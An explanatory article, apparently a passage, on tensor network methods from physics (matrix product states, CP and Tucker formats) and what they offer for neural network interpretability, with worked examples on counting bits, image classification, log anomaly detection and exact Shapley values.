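# What tensor network methods from physics offer for understanding neural networks

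## What is a tensor network, and what could it say about a neural network?

A tensor network is a large array of numbers written as many small arrays joined together. Physicists developed tensor networks to describe quantum systems of many particles, where the full array grows exponentially with the number of particles and soon exceeds any computer's memory. Psychometricians independently developed related constructions, and numerical analysts later supplied a common language and stable algorithms, as Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) recount in the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models*.

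A neural network is also a large object assembled from small arrays. It turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by multiplying it by tables of learned numbers, called weights, with simple nonlinear operations in between. A person can inspect every weight and still not know what the network has learned to compute. In physics, however, researchers can compute properties of the whole object from the small arrays of a tensor network. How far the same holds for a neural network depends on how much of it a tensor can describe.

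### Tensors, contraction and diagrams

Here, a tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. The number of indices is its order, so a single number has order 0, a vector has order 1 and a matrix has order 2. (Physicists often call this the rank, but that word has a different meaning below.) A tensor with $N$ indices that each take $d$ values has $d^N$ entries, so the storage it needs grows exponentially with its order.

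Contraction means multiplying the entries of two tensors and summing over an index that they share. Matrix multiplication is the familiar case, and Orús (2013), in *A Practical Introduction to Tensor Networks*, uses it as the first example:

$$C_{\alpha\gamma} = \sum_{\beta} A_{\alpha\beta} B_{\beta\gamma}$$

The shared index $\beta$ disappears, leaving $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ as the indices of the result. A tensor network is a set of tensors and a pattern of contractions between them.

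Such patterns are easier to draw than to write. In a notation that the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose introduced in 1971, each tensor is a box or circle and each index is a line coming out of it. A line that joins two boxes stands for a contraction. A line with a loose end is an index of the result, so the number of loose ends is the result's order. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) gives the example of a sum over thirteen indices and ten tensors. The formula is hard to read, but the drawing is a ladder with no loose ends, which shows that the result is a single number. The contractions can be done in any sequence without changing that number, although some sequences take far more computation than others.

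### Three formats

The formats in common use all generalise one fact about matrices. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix $M$ as a sum of outer products,

$$M = \sum_r \lambda_r \, u_r v_r^{\top},$$

where an outer product is the table formed by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of another. The vectors $u_r$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and so are the vectors $v_r$. The singular values $\lambda_r$ are never negative, and the number of nonzero ones is the rank of the matrix. By the Eckart–Young theorem, keeping the $k$ largest singular values and dropping the rest gives the closest possible matrix of rank $k$. Taylor demonstrates this on an image with 200 singular values, rebuilding it from 1, 7, 30 and then 100 of them.

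The CP decomposition (for "canonical polyadic") carries the same pattern over to more indices:

$$X_{i_1 \dots i_N} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r \, A^{(1)}_{i_1 r} A^{(2)}_{i_2 r} \cdots A^{(N)}_{i_N r}$$

The smallest $R$ that makes this exact is the CP rank. CP is compact, and under a fairly mild condition its factors are unique apart from their order and scale, so Tarasov and colleagues recommend it when the factors themselves should be interpretable. However, CP behaves poorly in numerical work. Finding the CP rank is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, and a best approximation for a chosen $R$ may not exist.

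The Tucker decomposition gives every index its own factor matrix and adds a core tensor $G$, whose entries weight each combination of factors:

$$X_{i_1 \dots i_N} = \sum_{r_1, \dots, r_N} G_{r_1 \dots r_N} \, A^{(1)}_{i_1 r_1} \cdots A^{(N)}_{i_N r_N}$$

SVD-based algorithms compute the Tucker decomposition reliably, but its core has as many indices as the original tensor, so the size of the core still grows exponentially with the number of indices.

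The matrix product state (MPS) arranges small tensors in a chain, one for each index. Numerical analysts call the same thing a tensor train.

$$X_{i_1 \dots i_N} = G^{(1)}_{i_1} G^{(2)}_{i_2} \cdots G^{(N)}_{i_N}$$

Position $n$ in the chain has one matrix $G^{(n)}_{i_n}$ for each value of the index $i_n$. Each entry of the big table is the product, in order, of the matching matrices from every position. The first matrix is a single row and the last is a single column, so the product is one number. The size of the index joining two neighbours is the bond dimension, usually written $\chi$. Storing the matrices takes about $N d \chi^2$ numbers, which grows only linearly with $N$ as long as $\chi$ stays fixed.

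### From a table to a chain

Repeated SVDs can turn any tensor into a chain. *Tensor trains, TT and QTT formats* (Oseledets, 2010) describes the procedure. We first arrange the entries as a matrix whose rows correspond to the first index and whose columns correspond to all the other indices combined. We take the SVD of this matrix, keep the left singular vectors as the first tensor of the chain, and multiply the singular values into the right singular vectors. We then rearrange this product so that its rows correspond to the new bond index together with the second index, and take the SVD again. After $N-1$ rounds, the whole tensor is a chain.

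The bond dimension at each link equals the rank of the matrix whose rows are labeled by the first $k$ indices, those before the link, and whose columns are labeled by the rest. This rank is the smallest bond dimension that any exact chain with the same index ordering can have at that link, as *Introduction to quantum entanglement in many-body systems* (2024) also states.

Dropping small singular values along the way gives an approximate chain with the same number of tensors but narrower bonds. The damage is under control. If the SVD at step $k$ discards an amount $\varepsilon_k$, measured as the square root of the sum of squared errors, then the final table $B$ differs from the original $A$ by at most

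$$\lVert A - B \rVert \le \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k \varepsilon_k^2}.$$

A user can therefore fix the total error in advance and let the procedure find the bond dimensions.

A chain needs fewer numbers than the table it replaces only when the table has the right kind of structure. *Introduction to matrix-product states and tensor networks* (Misguich, 2026) converts a random table with 14 two-valued indices into a chain. The bond dimensions double from 2 at the ends to 128 in the middle, the largest values possible. These dimensions imply that the chain holds 43,688 numbers, compared with 16,384 in the table.

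### The sum of twenty bits

Counting is a task with such structure. Take twenty bits $x_1, \dots, x_{20}$, each 0 or 1, and the function that returns their sum. Written as a table with one entry for every possible input, it has $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ entries. As a chain it is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & x_1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x_2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x_3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \cdots \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x_{19} \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_{20} \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

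Multiplying the first two pieces gives the row $(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$. Multiplying by the third gives $(1,\; x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$, and so on along the chain, until the final column adds $x_{20}$ and leaves the sum of all 20 bits. Each of the 18 middle tensors stores 8 numbers, in one $2 \times 2$ matrix for the bit value 0 and another for the value 1. Each end tensor stores 4, so the whole chain stores $18 \times 8 + 2 \times 4 = 152$ numbers.

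The bond dimension is 2 because the link between two groups of bits only has to carry a subtotal. If we split the bits into the first ten and the last ten, we can arrange the table as a matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. When the first ten bits add up to $a$ and the last ten to $b$, the entry is $a + b$, which is $a \times 1 + 1 \times b$. The matrix is therefore a sum of two outer products, so it has rank 2.

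The other formats do less well on the same function.

| Format | Numbers stored | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 1,048,576 | one entry per input |
| Tucker | 1,048,656 | the core is as large as the table, plus 80 numbers in the factors |
| CP | 800 | 20 terms, each with 20 vectors of length 2 |
| Matrix product state | 152 | bond dimension 2 |

Oseledets gives the CP rank of such a sum as the number of variables, here 20. The example also shows how a best CP approximation can fail to exist. For any small number $t$, the expression

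$$\frac{(1 + t x_1)(1 + t x_2) \cdots (1 + t x_{20}) - 1}{t}$$

has only two CP terms, and it comes as close to the sum as one likes when $t$ shrinks. It never arrives. Meanwhile the two terms have coefficients $1/t$ and $-1/t$, which grow without limit and nearly cancel, so a program fitting two terms to this table would chase ever larger numbers. The chain has no such trouble.

The bond dimension needed depends on the order of the variables. For example, suppose a function of twenty bits returns 1 when the last ten bits repeat the first ten and 0 otherwise. With the bits in their original order, the middle link must carry all ten bits, which takes a bond dimension of 1,024. If each bit is placed next to its copy, a bond dimension of 2 is enough. Physical systems often have a natural order, but someone has to choose one for the inputs of a neural network.

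### Why physicists needed this

The simplest quantum particle to consider is a spin with two basic states, 0 and 1. A quantum state of $N$ spins assigns a number, called an amplitude, to each of the $2^N$ arrangements of zeros and ones, so it is a tensor of order $N$. Orús points out that for the roughly $10^{23}$ particles in an everyday piece of matter, the number of arrangements is far larger than the estimated $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

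Most of those conceivable states never matter, and the reason has to do with entanglement. Two parts of a system are entangled when the table of amplitudes does not factor into one table for the left part times another for the right. An SVD across the cut measures how far it is from factoring. The squared singular values $p_r = \lambda_r^2$ add up to one, and the entanglement entropy is

$$S = -\sum_r p_r \log p_r.$$

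The entropy is zero when a single term is enough. Two spins that are certain to agree, with both outcomes equally likely, have two equal singular values and an entropy of $\log 2$. A bond dimension of $\chi$ allows at most $\chi$ terms, so the entropy is at most $\log \chi$. The bond dimension therefore limits how much the two sides can depend on each other. An entropy of $S$ requires a bond dimension of at least $e^S$, so the minimum bond dimension grows exponentially with the entropy.

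The states physicists care about most are weakly entangled. When particles interact only with near neighbours and there is an energy gap above the lowest state, that state typically obeys an area law: the entropy of a region grows with the size of its boundary, not its volume. In a one-dimensional chain, the boundary at a cut is a single point, so the entanglement stays bounded however long the chain becomes. An MPS can then approximate the state efficiently, according to *Tensor Networks for Materials Simulation and Quantum Chemistry* (2026), though *Entanglement and tensor network states* (2013) explains that this result comes with conditions on which entropy one uses. These efficient approximations are why the density-matrix renormalization group works so well in one dimension. The method, which Steve White introduced in 1992, searches for the lowest-energy state among MPSs of limited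 bond dimension.

A standard example, the W state, closely resembles the sum of bits. It is an equally weighted combination of all arrangements in which exactly one spin is 1. Writing it term by term and joining the terms into a chain would give a bond dimension of $N$, but Misguich shows that 2 is enough, because the bond index only has to record whether the single 1 has already occurred. Misguich also notes that highly entangled states, long stretches of time evolution, critical systems and most problems in two or more dimensions can still require too much computation.

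Tensor networks succeed in physics because physical interactions are local. A neural network's weights come from training on data, which does not guarantee small bond dimensions, so whether they are small has to be checked case by case.

### Gauge freedom

Different sets of small tensors can produce the same large tensor. At any link in a chain, we can multiply the tensor on the left by an invertible matrix $X$ and the tensor on the right by $X^{-1}$. This changes both small tensors, but $X$ and $X^{-1}$ cancel across the link, so the large tensor stays the same. Physicists call this gauge freedom.

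The counting chain shows why this matters for anyone hoping to read a network. Insert $X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ followed by its inverse at every link, and each middle matrix changes as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 - x & x \\ -x & 1 + x \end{pmatrix}$$

The new chain also counts bits correctly, but few readers would recognise a running total in it. A less carefully chosen $X$ would fill the matrices with arbitrary decimals. A rectangular $X$ could widen the bonds without changing what the chain represents.

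Ordinary neural networks have the same kind of freedom. In GPT-2, an early language model, each attention head compares two positions in a text using the product of two weight matrices. Inserting a matrix and its inverse between the two would change the weights but not the product, so the individual weights have no fixed meaning there either.

For chains and other networks without loops, a sweep of matrix factorisations solves this problem. It brings the network into a canonical form, in which the tensors on either side of a chosen point supply perpendicular directions of length one. The singular values at that point are then those of the whole tensor across the cut, so discarding the smallest ones gives the optimal truncation. This form also fixes the gauge, except where singular values coincide. *The density-matrix renormalization group in the age of matrix product states* (2010) treats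 the usual ways of writing an MPS as particular choices of gauge. Networks with loops have no equally simple solution.

### What interpretability research wants

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms a neural network has learned. Most of its methods work from activations, the intermediate numbers a network produces while processing a particular input. Researchers record activations over many inputs, look for patterns, and then alter or delete some activations to see how the output changes.

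A popular tool of this sort is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few active features at a time. Its first half turns an activation vector into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its second half adds up one fixed direction for each active feature, and training pushes the sum towards the original vector. A feature may correspond to something a person can name, such as a language or a topic. But the features depend on the SAE's training data, so they won't reflect a behaviour that no recorded input triggers.

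Weight-based analysis uses the network's parameters and no input data. Any conclusions it reaches cover every possible input. A counting chain for 200 bits would need only 1,592 numbers. Nobody could test it on all $2^{200}$ inputs, but multiplying two of its matrices shows that it adds.

In ordinary networks, element-wise nonlinearities prevent us from combining the weights of different layers in advance. The best known is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. Without it, a stack of layers would be a series of matrix multiplications, and we could multiply all the weight matrices together in advance to get a single matrix describing the whole network. With a ReLU between two layers, the first multiplication needs an actual input and has to finish before the second can start. Taylor draws the nonlinearity as a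 bubble around the part of the diagram that has to contract to a single tensor before the calculation can go on.

This is more than a bookkeeping difficulty, because the weights alone do not determine how much an input matters. Suppose a unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $x_1$ is 3. If $x_2$ is 0, the output is 3, and if $x_2$ is 2, the output is 1. Once $x_2$ reaches 3, the output is 0 and small changes in $x_1$ may have no effect. A layer with $n$ such units can have up to $2^n$ patterns of on and off units, each with its own linear map, and the input determines which map applies.

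Multiplication is a nonlinearity without this defect. The product of two weighted sums expands into

$$\Big(\sum_i a_i x_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j b_j x_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \, x_i x_j,$$

and the weight $a_i b_j$ on each pair of inputs is the same whatever the input happens to be. This is the idea behind bilinear layers, which multiply two linear maps of their input element by element and so remain within what a tensor can describe.

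### From notation to models

The least ambitious way to apply tensor networks to neural networks is to use only their diagrams. Taylor diagrams all of GPT-2 and then builds an induction head by hand. An induction head is a circuit that continues a repeated sequence. After "The quick brown fox" and a second "the quick brown", it predicts "fox". Taylor makes the circuit from matrices close to the identity and an attention pattern that always selects the previous position, then tests it on six random vectors repeated three times. The circuit reproduces the attention pattern that earlier researchers had found in trained models.

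Two works from 2026 extend the notation in other ways. Wang-Maścianica and Khatri (2026), in *Graphical einops*, turn such diagrams into a proof system for tensor programs. One can use it to show, for instance, that reordering the queries of an attention layer reorders its outputs, or to replace an attention mask (the rule for which positions can draw information from which) with a step carried out beforehand. Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, draws the main components of Steerling-8B, a language model built to be interpretable, and translates the drawing into 33 lines of code. Both works are useful for thinking and programming, but they are the weakest of the uses, because a better language for architectures does not by itself reveal anything new about what a network has learned.

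Stronger claims come from using a tensor network to describe an existing model, by finding a chain or other format that reproduces the model's behaviour. This is possible even with ReLUs, because a network that takes twenty bits as input still defines a table with $2^{20}$ entries, which repeated SVDs would turn into a chain. For continuous inputs, *Tensorization of neural networks for improved privacy and interpretability* (2025) defines a version in which each tensor of the chain depends on one input variable through a small set of chosen functions. It is not always necessary to fill in the whole table. Tensor cross interpolation, which Misguich describes, builds an approximate chain from a number of evaluations proportional to $N d \chi^2$, an expression that equals 160 for twenty bits and bond dimension 2. The value of the description then depends on whether the bond dimension is small,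 and on whether a chain that gives the right outputs also matches how the network computes them.

Tensor networks can also constrain a neural network's architecture. The designer replaces ReLUs and similar operations with multiplications before training, then trains the network much as usual. The trained weights form a tensor network without any approximation. It is not yet clear how much this restriction reduces performance.

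Finally, the tensor network can be the model itself, with a chain trained directly on data in place of a neural network. We can then answer questions about all possible inputs with short calculations. To find the counting chain's average output over its 1,048,576 inputs, we add the two matrices stored at each position, multiply the twenty sums together and divide by the number of inputs. The product is 10,485,760, so the average is exactly 10.

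## What can be computed exactly when the model itself is a matrix product state?

Someone who already knew the answer chose the entries of the counting chain. Training on data can also set the entries, and the same short calculations still work whatever values it produces. But the resulting model is usually less accurate than a neural network.

### A chain that classifies images

Stoudenmire and Schwab (2016), in *Supervised Learning With Quantum-Inspired Tensor Networks*, trained a matrix product state to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. They shrank each image to 14 × 14 pixels and ordered the 196 pixels along a zigzag path.

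The first step turns every pixel into a short vector. A pixel with value $x$, from 0 for white to 1 for black, becomes

$$\phi(x) = \left(\cos\tfrac{\pi x}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{\pi x}{2}\right),$$

so white is $(1, 0)$, black is $(0, 1)$ and grey lies in between. The outer product of all these vectors is a tensor with one entry for each way of choosing the first or second component at every pixel. The classifier multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results, which gives a score for each digit $\ell$:

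$$f^{\ell}(x) = \sum_{s_1 \dots s_N} W^{\ell}_{s_1 \dots s_N}\, \phi_{s_1}(x_1) \cdots \phi_{s_N}(x_N).$$

With 196 pixels, $W^{\ell}$ has $2^{196}$ entries, or about $10^{59}$, so Stoudenmire and Schwab wrote it as a matrix product state, which can score an image without building any tensor of that size. Each position in the chain stores two matrices, which are added with weights $\cos(\pi x/2)$ and $\sin(\pi x/2)$, where $x$ is the value of the pixel at that position. The 196 resulting matrices are then multiplied together. One tensor in the chain has an extra index for the digit, so the product is a list of ten scores, and the model predicts the digit whose score is largest in absolute value.

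Training sweeps back and forth along the chain, as in the density-matrix renormalization group. At each step, the algorithm contracts two neighbouring tensors into one and adjusts the merged tensor while holding the rest of the chain fixed. The adjustment reduces the squared error on the training images, where the target score is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. The algorithm then splits the merged tensor with an SVD, keeps the largest singular values and moves one position along the chain. At a bond dimension of 120, the merged tensor has $120 \times 2 \times 2 \times 120 \times 10 = 576{,}000$ entries. The number of singular values kept, and therefore the bond dimension, can differ from link to link. The computation per sweep grows linearly with the number of pixels and the number of training images, and with the cube of the bond dimension.

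The error on MNIST's 10,000 test images was about 5% at a bond dimension of 10, about 2% at 20, and 0.97% at 120. These results showed in 2016 that the physicists' method could learn from real data, but neural networks already did better on MNIST. The dataset is now too easy to distinguish between good models.

Fashion-MNIST, which has ten kinds of clothing in place of digits, is a little harder. *Geometric Prototype Learning in Quantum Hilbert Space with Matrix Product States* (2026) trains one chain per category on this dataset and reaches 84.8% accuracy on the test images, compared with 87.7% for a plain fully connected network and 90.4% for a convolutional network. The chains' accuracy also varies more, with a standard deviation of about four percentage points, compared with about half a point for the two networks.

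Grid-shaped tensor networks suit images better than chains, which can place vertically adjacent pixels far apart. Valverde, García Olaizola and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models* that grids have performed comparably to traditional architectures on these two datasets, with fewer parameters. However, contracting a grid exactly is intractable in general, so grids lose the exact calculations that make chains attractive. Another approach keeps the chain but connects every tensor to all the inputs, which removes the need to choose an input order. Ciolli, Nørskov and colleagues (2026) found in *(MPO)^2* that this improves on earlier tensor-based polynomial models.

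### Squaring the output

A classifier answers one question about an input. A generative model assigns a probability to every possible input, and can answer many more. Han, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Generative Modeling Using Matrix Product States*, built one by borrowing a rule from quantum mechanics, where the probability of an outcome is the square of its amplitude. If $\Psi(v)$ is the output of the chain for a string of bits $v$, then

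$$P(v) = \frac{\Psi(v)^2}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{v} \Psi(v)^2.$$

Squaring keeps the probabilities from being negative, and dividing by $Z$ makes them add up to one. Han and colleagues made every pixel either black or white, and its color determines which of the two matrices at its position is used. Training adjusts the chain, again in sweeps, to make the training images as probable as possible.

The sum $Z$ has $2^N$ terms, and for most models of this kind nobody can compute it. For a chain, we can do the sum one variable at a time. We write $\Psi(v)^2$ as two copies of the chain and sum over the first bit. The result is a $\chi \times \chi$ matrix $L_1$, where $\chi$ is the bond dimension. Each further bit updates this matrix:

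$$L_k = \sum_{v_k} \left(A^{(k)}_{v_k}\right)^{\top} L_{k-1}\, A^{(k)}_{v_k}.$$

Here $A^{(k)}_{v_k}$ is the matrix stored at position $k$ for the bit value $v_k$. After the last bit, $L_k$ is a single number, $Z$. $L_k$ never has more than $\chi^2$ entries, however many bits we have summed over, because only one bond index on each copy connects the two sides of the chain. The same procedure from the other end gives a matrix $R$ that summarises everything to the right.

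Other calculations follow from these summaries. To find the distribution of one variable, known as its marginal, we sum over all the others. To find a conditional probability, we fix the known variables at their values instead of summing over them. To sample, we draw the last bit from its marginal, then work back to the first, drawing each bit from its conditional distribution given the bits already drawn. We compute the entropy across a cut from the singular values there, which we can read from the canonical form.

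| Calculation, for two-valued variables | Cost grows as |
|---|---|
| The constant $Z$ | $N\chi^3$ |
| Marginal or conditional distribution of one variable | $N\chi^3$ |
| One sample, from end to end, in canonical form | $N\chi^2$ |
| One sample with some bits fixed in between | $N\chi^3$ |
| Entropy across one cut, in canonical form | $\chi^3$ |

For a chain of 784 pixels with a bond dimension of 800, $N\chi^3$ is about $4 \times 10^{11}$, a routine number of operations for a modern computer. The sum that this calculation replaces has $2^{784}$ terms.

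A language model also assigns an exact probability to a text and samples from its own distribution, one token at a time from left to right. But it has no efficient way to sum over possible beginnings of a text given its end. In a matrix product state, we can fix or sum over variables at any position. Han and colleagues used this to sample the missing pixels of a partly deleted image from their exact conditional distribution.

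### A marginal on three bits

A chain of three variables is small enough to check by hand. We can take the counting chain for three bits as $\Psi$, so that the probability of a string is proportional to the square of its number of ones:

$$\Psi(x_1, x_2, x_3) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x_1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x_2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = x_1 + x_2 + x_3.$$

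To find the marginal of the middle bit, we first sum over the outer two. The left piece is $(1, 0)$ or $(1, 1)$, and the right piece is $(0, 1)$ or $(1, 1)$ written as a column. Adding up the outer product of each piece with itself gives

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The weight of a value of $x_2$ is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $L M R M^{\top}$, where $M$ is the middle matrix for that value. For $x_2 = 0$, $M$ is the identity and the weight is $2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6$. For $x_2 = 1$,

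$$M R M^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the weight is $10 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 18$. So $Z = 24$ and $P(x_2 = 1) = 18/24 = 3/4$. Listing the strings confirms this. Those with $x_2 = 1$ are 010, 110, 011 and 111, and their squared counts are 1, 4, 4 and 9.

If we know $x_3 = 1$, we drop the $x_3 = 0$ term from $R$. The weights become 5 and 13, so the conditional probability that $x_2 = 1$ is 13/18, slightly less than before. With 200 bits on each side of the middle one, $L$ and $R$ would still be $2 \times 2$ matrices.

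### Exact answers about an imperfect model

These calculations are exact statements about the model. The model may still be a poor description of the data.

Han and colleagues first trained a chain on a toy set of 4 × 4 images that contain only vertical bars or only horizontal stripes. These make up 30 of the 65,536 possible images. The chain gave each of the 30 almost exactly the right probability, and all of the million samples they drew from it were valid.

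On MNIST the results were much weaker. With 1,000 training images and a maximum bond dimension of 800, many of the samples were not recognisable as digits, although the margins were blank and the dark pixels formed pen strokes. The model filled in missing columns better than missing rows, because flattening an image row by row puts vertical neighbours far apart in the chain. It also overfitted the 1,000 images, and its fit to new images soon began to worsen. With 60,000 training images, that fit kept improving throughout the 75 training loops shown.

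Training can fail even with exact gradients, because gradient descent can follow them into a local minimum. *Initialization and training of matrix product state probabilistic models* (2025) shows that a randomly initialised matrix product state fails to reach the best solution under standard gradient descent, and proposes better starting points and a different descent method.

### Explaining alarms in computer logs

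Anomaly detection is a natural use for a model with exact probabilities. The model is trained on normal events, and any new event to which it assigns too low a probability is flagged. *Tensor Networks for Explainable Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (Aizpurua, Palmer and Orús, 2024) applies this method to records of computer activity from the security company CounterCraft. The data covered five days and 674,704 events, of which 1,007 belonged to attacks. Each event was encoded as 23 features, derived from information such as which program started a process and under which user name.

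Aizpurua and colleagues trained the chain on the earliest 70% of the benign events and tested it on the rest together with all the attacks. With a tuned threshold, it flagged 83.5% of the attack events on average, including some of every type, and 1.39% of the benign ones. They conclude that the chain rivals conventional models such as autoencoders, which learn to compress and rebuild normal data. However, they compare false positive rates only in a plot and do not tabulate the conventional models' detection rates.

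Benign events are so common that even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. The test set should contain roughly 202,000 benign events, so a rate of 1.39% means about 2,800 false alarms, against about 840 attack events correctly flagged. Fewer than a quarter of the alarms would then be real. The paper also reports a precision of 92.3%, which does not fit these figures if precision has its usual meaning, the share of alarms that are real.

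Aizpurua and colleagues computed the explanations directly from the matrix product state. The observed value of one feature, the path of the parent process, had an average probability of 0.87 in benign events and 0.03 in attacks, so an analyst can see that an unusual parent process contributed to the alarm. Conditional probabilities show how features depend on each other. For example, fixing feature 21 at the value 0 raised the probability of the most common value of feature 1 from 0.54 to 0.78. They also computed the entropy of each feature, to measure how strongly it depends on the rest, and the mutual information of each pair.

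To explain why an event was flagged, Aizpurua and colleagues multiply the probabilities of its individual features and treat the product as the event's probability. This is correct only if the features are independent, or if each probability is conditional on the features before it. In the three-bit example, the string 000 has probability 0, but each of its bits has a marginal probability of 1/4, which gives a product of 1/64. An attack that combined ordinary features in an impossible way would therefore look harmless in a list of feature probabilities. The error is in the explanation and could be repaired, since the chain can compute the correct joint probability.

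The entropies are harder to repair, because they depend on the amplitudes and not only on the probabilities. If two bits have amplitudes of 1/2 for all four combinations, they are independent fair coins, and the entropy between them is zero. Changing the amplitude of 11 to $-1/2$ leaves every probability the same but raises the entropy to $\log 2$, the maximum for two bits. The mutual information that Aizpurua and colleagues compute from these entropies rises from 0 to $2 \log 2$, although neither coin carries any information about the other. Han and colleagues had already warned that training may produce such sign changes and so increase the entanglement unnecessarily. For discrete features, computing the ordinary mutual information from the chain's pairwise probabilities avoids the problem.

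The CounterCraft data are not public, and all three authors work at Multiverse Computing, which develops tensor network software, so an independent test is valuable. *Explaining Anomalies with Tensor Networks* (Hohenfeld, Beuerle and Mounzer, 2025) extended the method to real-valued features and tested it on three public datasets, of heartbeats, satellite images and emails. The paper also tested tree-shaped tensor networks, which allow the same exact calculations because they have no loops. It measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal case.

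| Model | Heartbeats | Satellite images | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix product state | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Tree tensor network | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Autoencoder | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The tensor networks performed competitively here, though an isolation forest, a simple method based on random splits of the data, did better than both on emails. In one abnormal heartbeat, the marginals highlighted a sharp rise and reversal at the end of the recording, a sign of a known type of arrhythmia. The tensor networks had 1.5 to 2.5 times as many parameters as the autoencoder and were slow to train. They also needed double-precision arithmetic, even on these small datasets, because the probability of any single input is so small.

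### Shapley values

Many users want a single number for how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The most widely used answer comes from game theory. Imagine that we start with all features unknown and reveal them one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in the expected output at the moment we reveal it. For $n$ features,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \Big( V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S) \Big),$$

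where $S$ runs over all sets of features that leave out feature $i$. $V(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their actual values and we draw the others from a chosen distribution.

For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if two bits are both 1 and 0 otherwise, and we draw unknown bits by tossing fair coins. For the input $(1, 1)$, the expected output is 1/4 with no bits revealed, 1/2 with one revealed and 1 with both. A bit adds 1/4 if it is revealed first and 1/2 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3/8. The two Shapley values sum to 3/4, which is the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 1/4.

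With 50 features, the Shapley formula has $2^{49}$ terms for each feature, and each term contains averages. SHAP software, which applies Shapley values to machine learning, therefore often relies on sampling or other approximations. Computing the values exactly is NP-hard for neural networks.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) gives the first exact algorithm for computing SHAP values when the model is a tensor network. It treats each set $S$ as a row of switches, one per feature. A small fixed tensor at each feature passes the model either the actual value or a randomly drawn one, depending on the switch. Another tensor network holds the weights from the formula. Contracting these with the model and the input distribution sums over all the switch settings at once.

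Contracting a tensor network of arbitrary shape can be intractable. Marzouk and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-hard in that case, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. But if the model and the distribution are both chains, the weights can be a chain too, and the three combine position by position into a single chain. Computing the exact values then takes polynomial time.

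They also parallelise well, because contracting a chain means multiplying a row of matrices, and separate processors can multiply neighbouring pairs at the same time. A chain of 1,024 matrices then takes 10 rounds. With enough processors, the time grows as the square of the logarithm of the number of features. The same result covers decision trees, ensembles of trees, linear models and linear recurrent networks, since these can all be rewritten as chains.

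A polynomial-time computation can still be slow. The chain of weights has bonds of size $n^2$, which multiply the bond dimensions of the model and the distribution. For 23 features, a model with bond dimension 120 and independent inputs, the combined bonds could have $529 \times 120 = 63{,}480$ values. Many of the entries are zero, which reduces the computation, but the work is purely theoretical and reports no running times.

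### Wide networks and deep networks

Marzouk and colleagues also apply their method to binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations are all $+1$ or $-1$. Each neuron counts the inputs that match the sign of their weights and outputs $+1$ if the count reaches a threshold $R$.

For any fixed network width, Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time, whatever the depth. Limiting only the depth leaves the problem NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer, because a wide layer can check every clause of a logical formula at once.

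The counting chain suggests why. To evaluate a layer while reading its inputs one by one, a chain must carry a running count for every neuron. Each count matters only up to $R$, so $W$ neurons need roughly $R^W$ combinations of counts. This factor appears in the running time that Marzouk and colleagues derive for converting the network to a chain. If the width is fixed but the thresholds can grow with the number of inputs, the time is polynomial with an exponent that depends on the width. If the thresholds are also fixed, the exponent doesn't depend on the width or the thresholds.

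In practice, this result covers only very narrow networks. With a threshold of 5, ten neurons give about 10 million combinations and twenty give about $10^{14}$. The result doesn't apply to ordinary real-valued networks, since the exact problem is intractable even for one sigmoid neuron with binary inputs.

### Where the unknown features come from

A Shapley value depends on the distribution used to fill in the unknown features. The results for binarised networks hold if the features are independent, if the distribution is given by a list of observed examples, or if it is a chain. Chains are a broad class that includes hidden Markov models and the generative models of Han and colleagues.

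However, in the version that Marzouk and colleagues analyse, the replacement values do not depend on the values of the features that are kept fixed, so the calculation can include unrealistic inputs even if the distribution has realistic correlations. For example, if the program name and path in a computer log always match, the calculation will still combine one program's name with another's path and include the model's output for an event that could never happen. The attributions are exact for this definition of $V(S)$, but a different definition would give different attributions.

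### Attribution and mechanism

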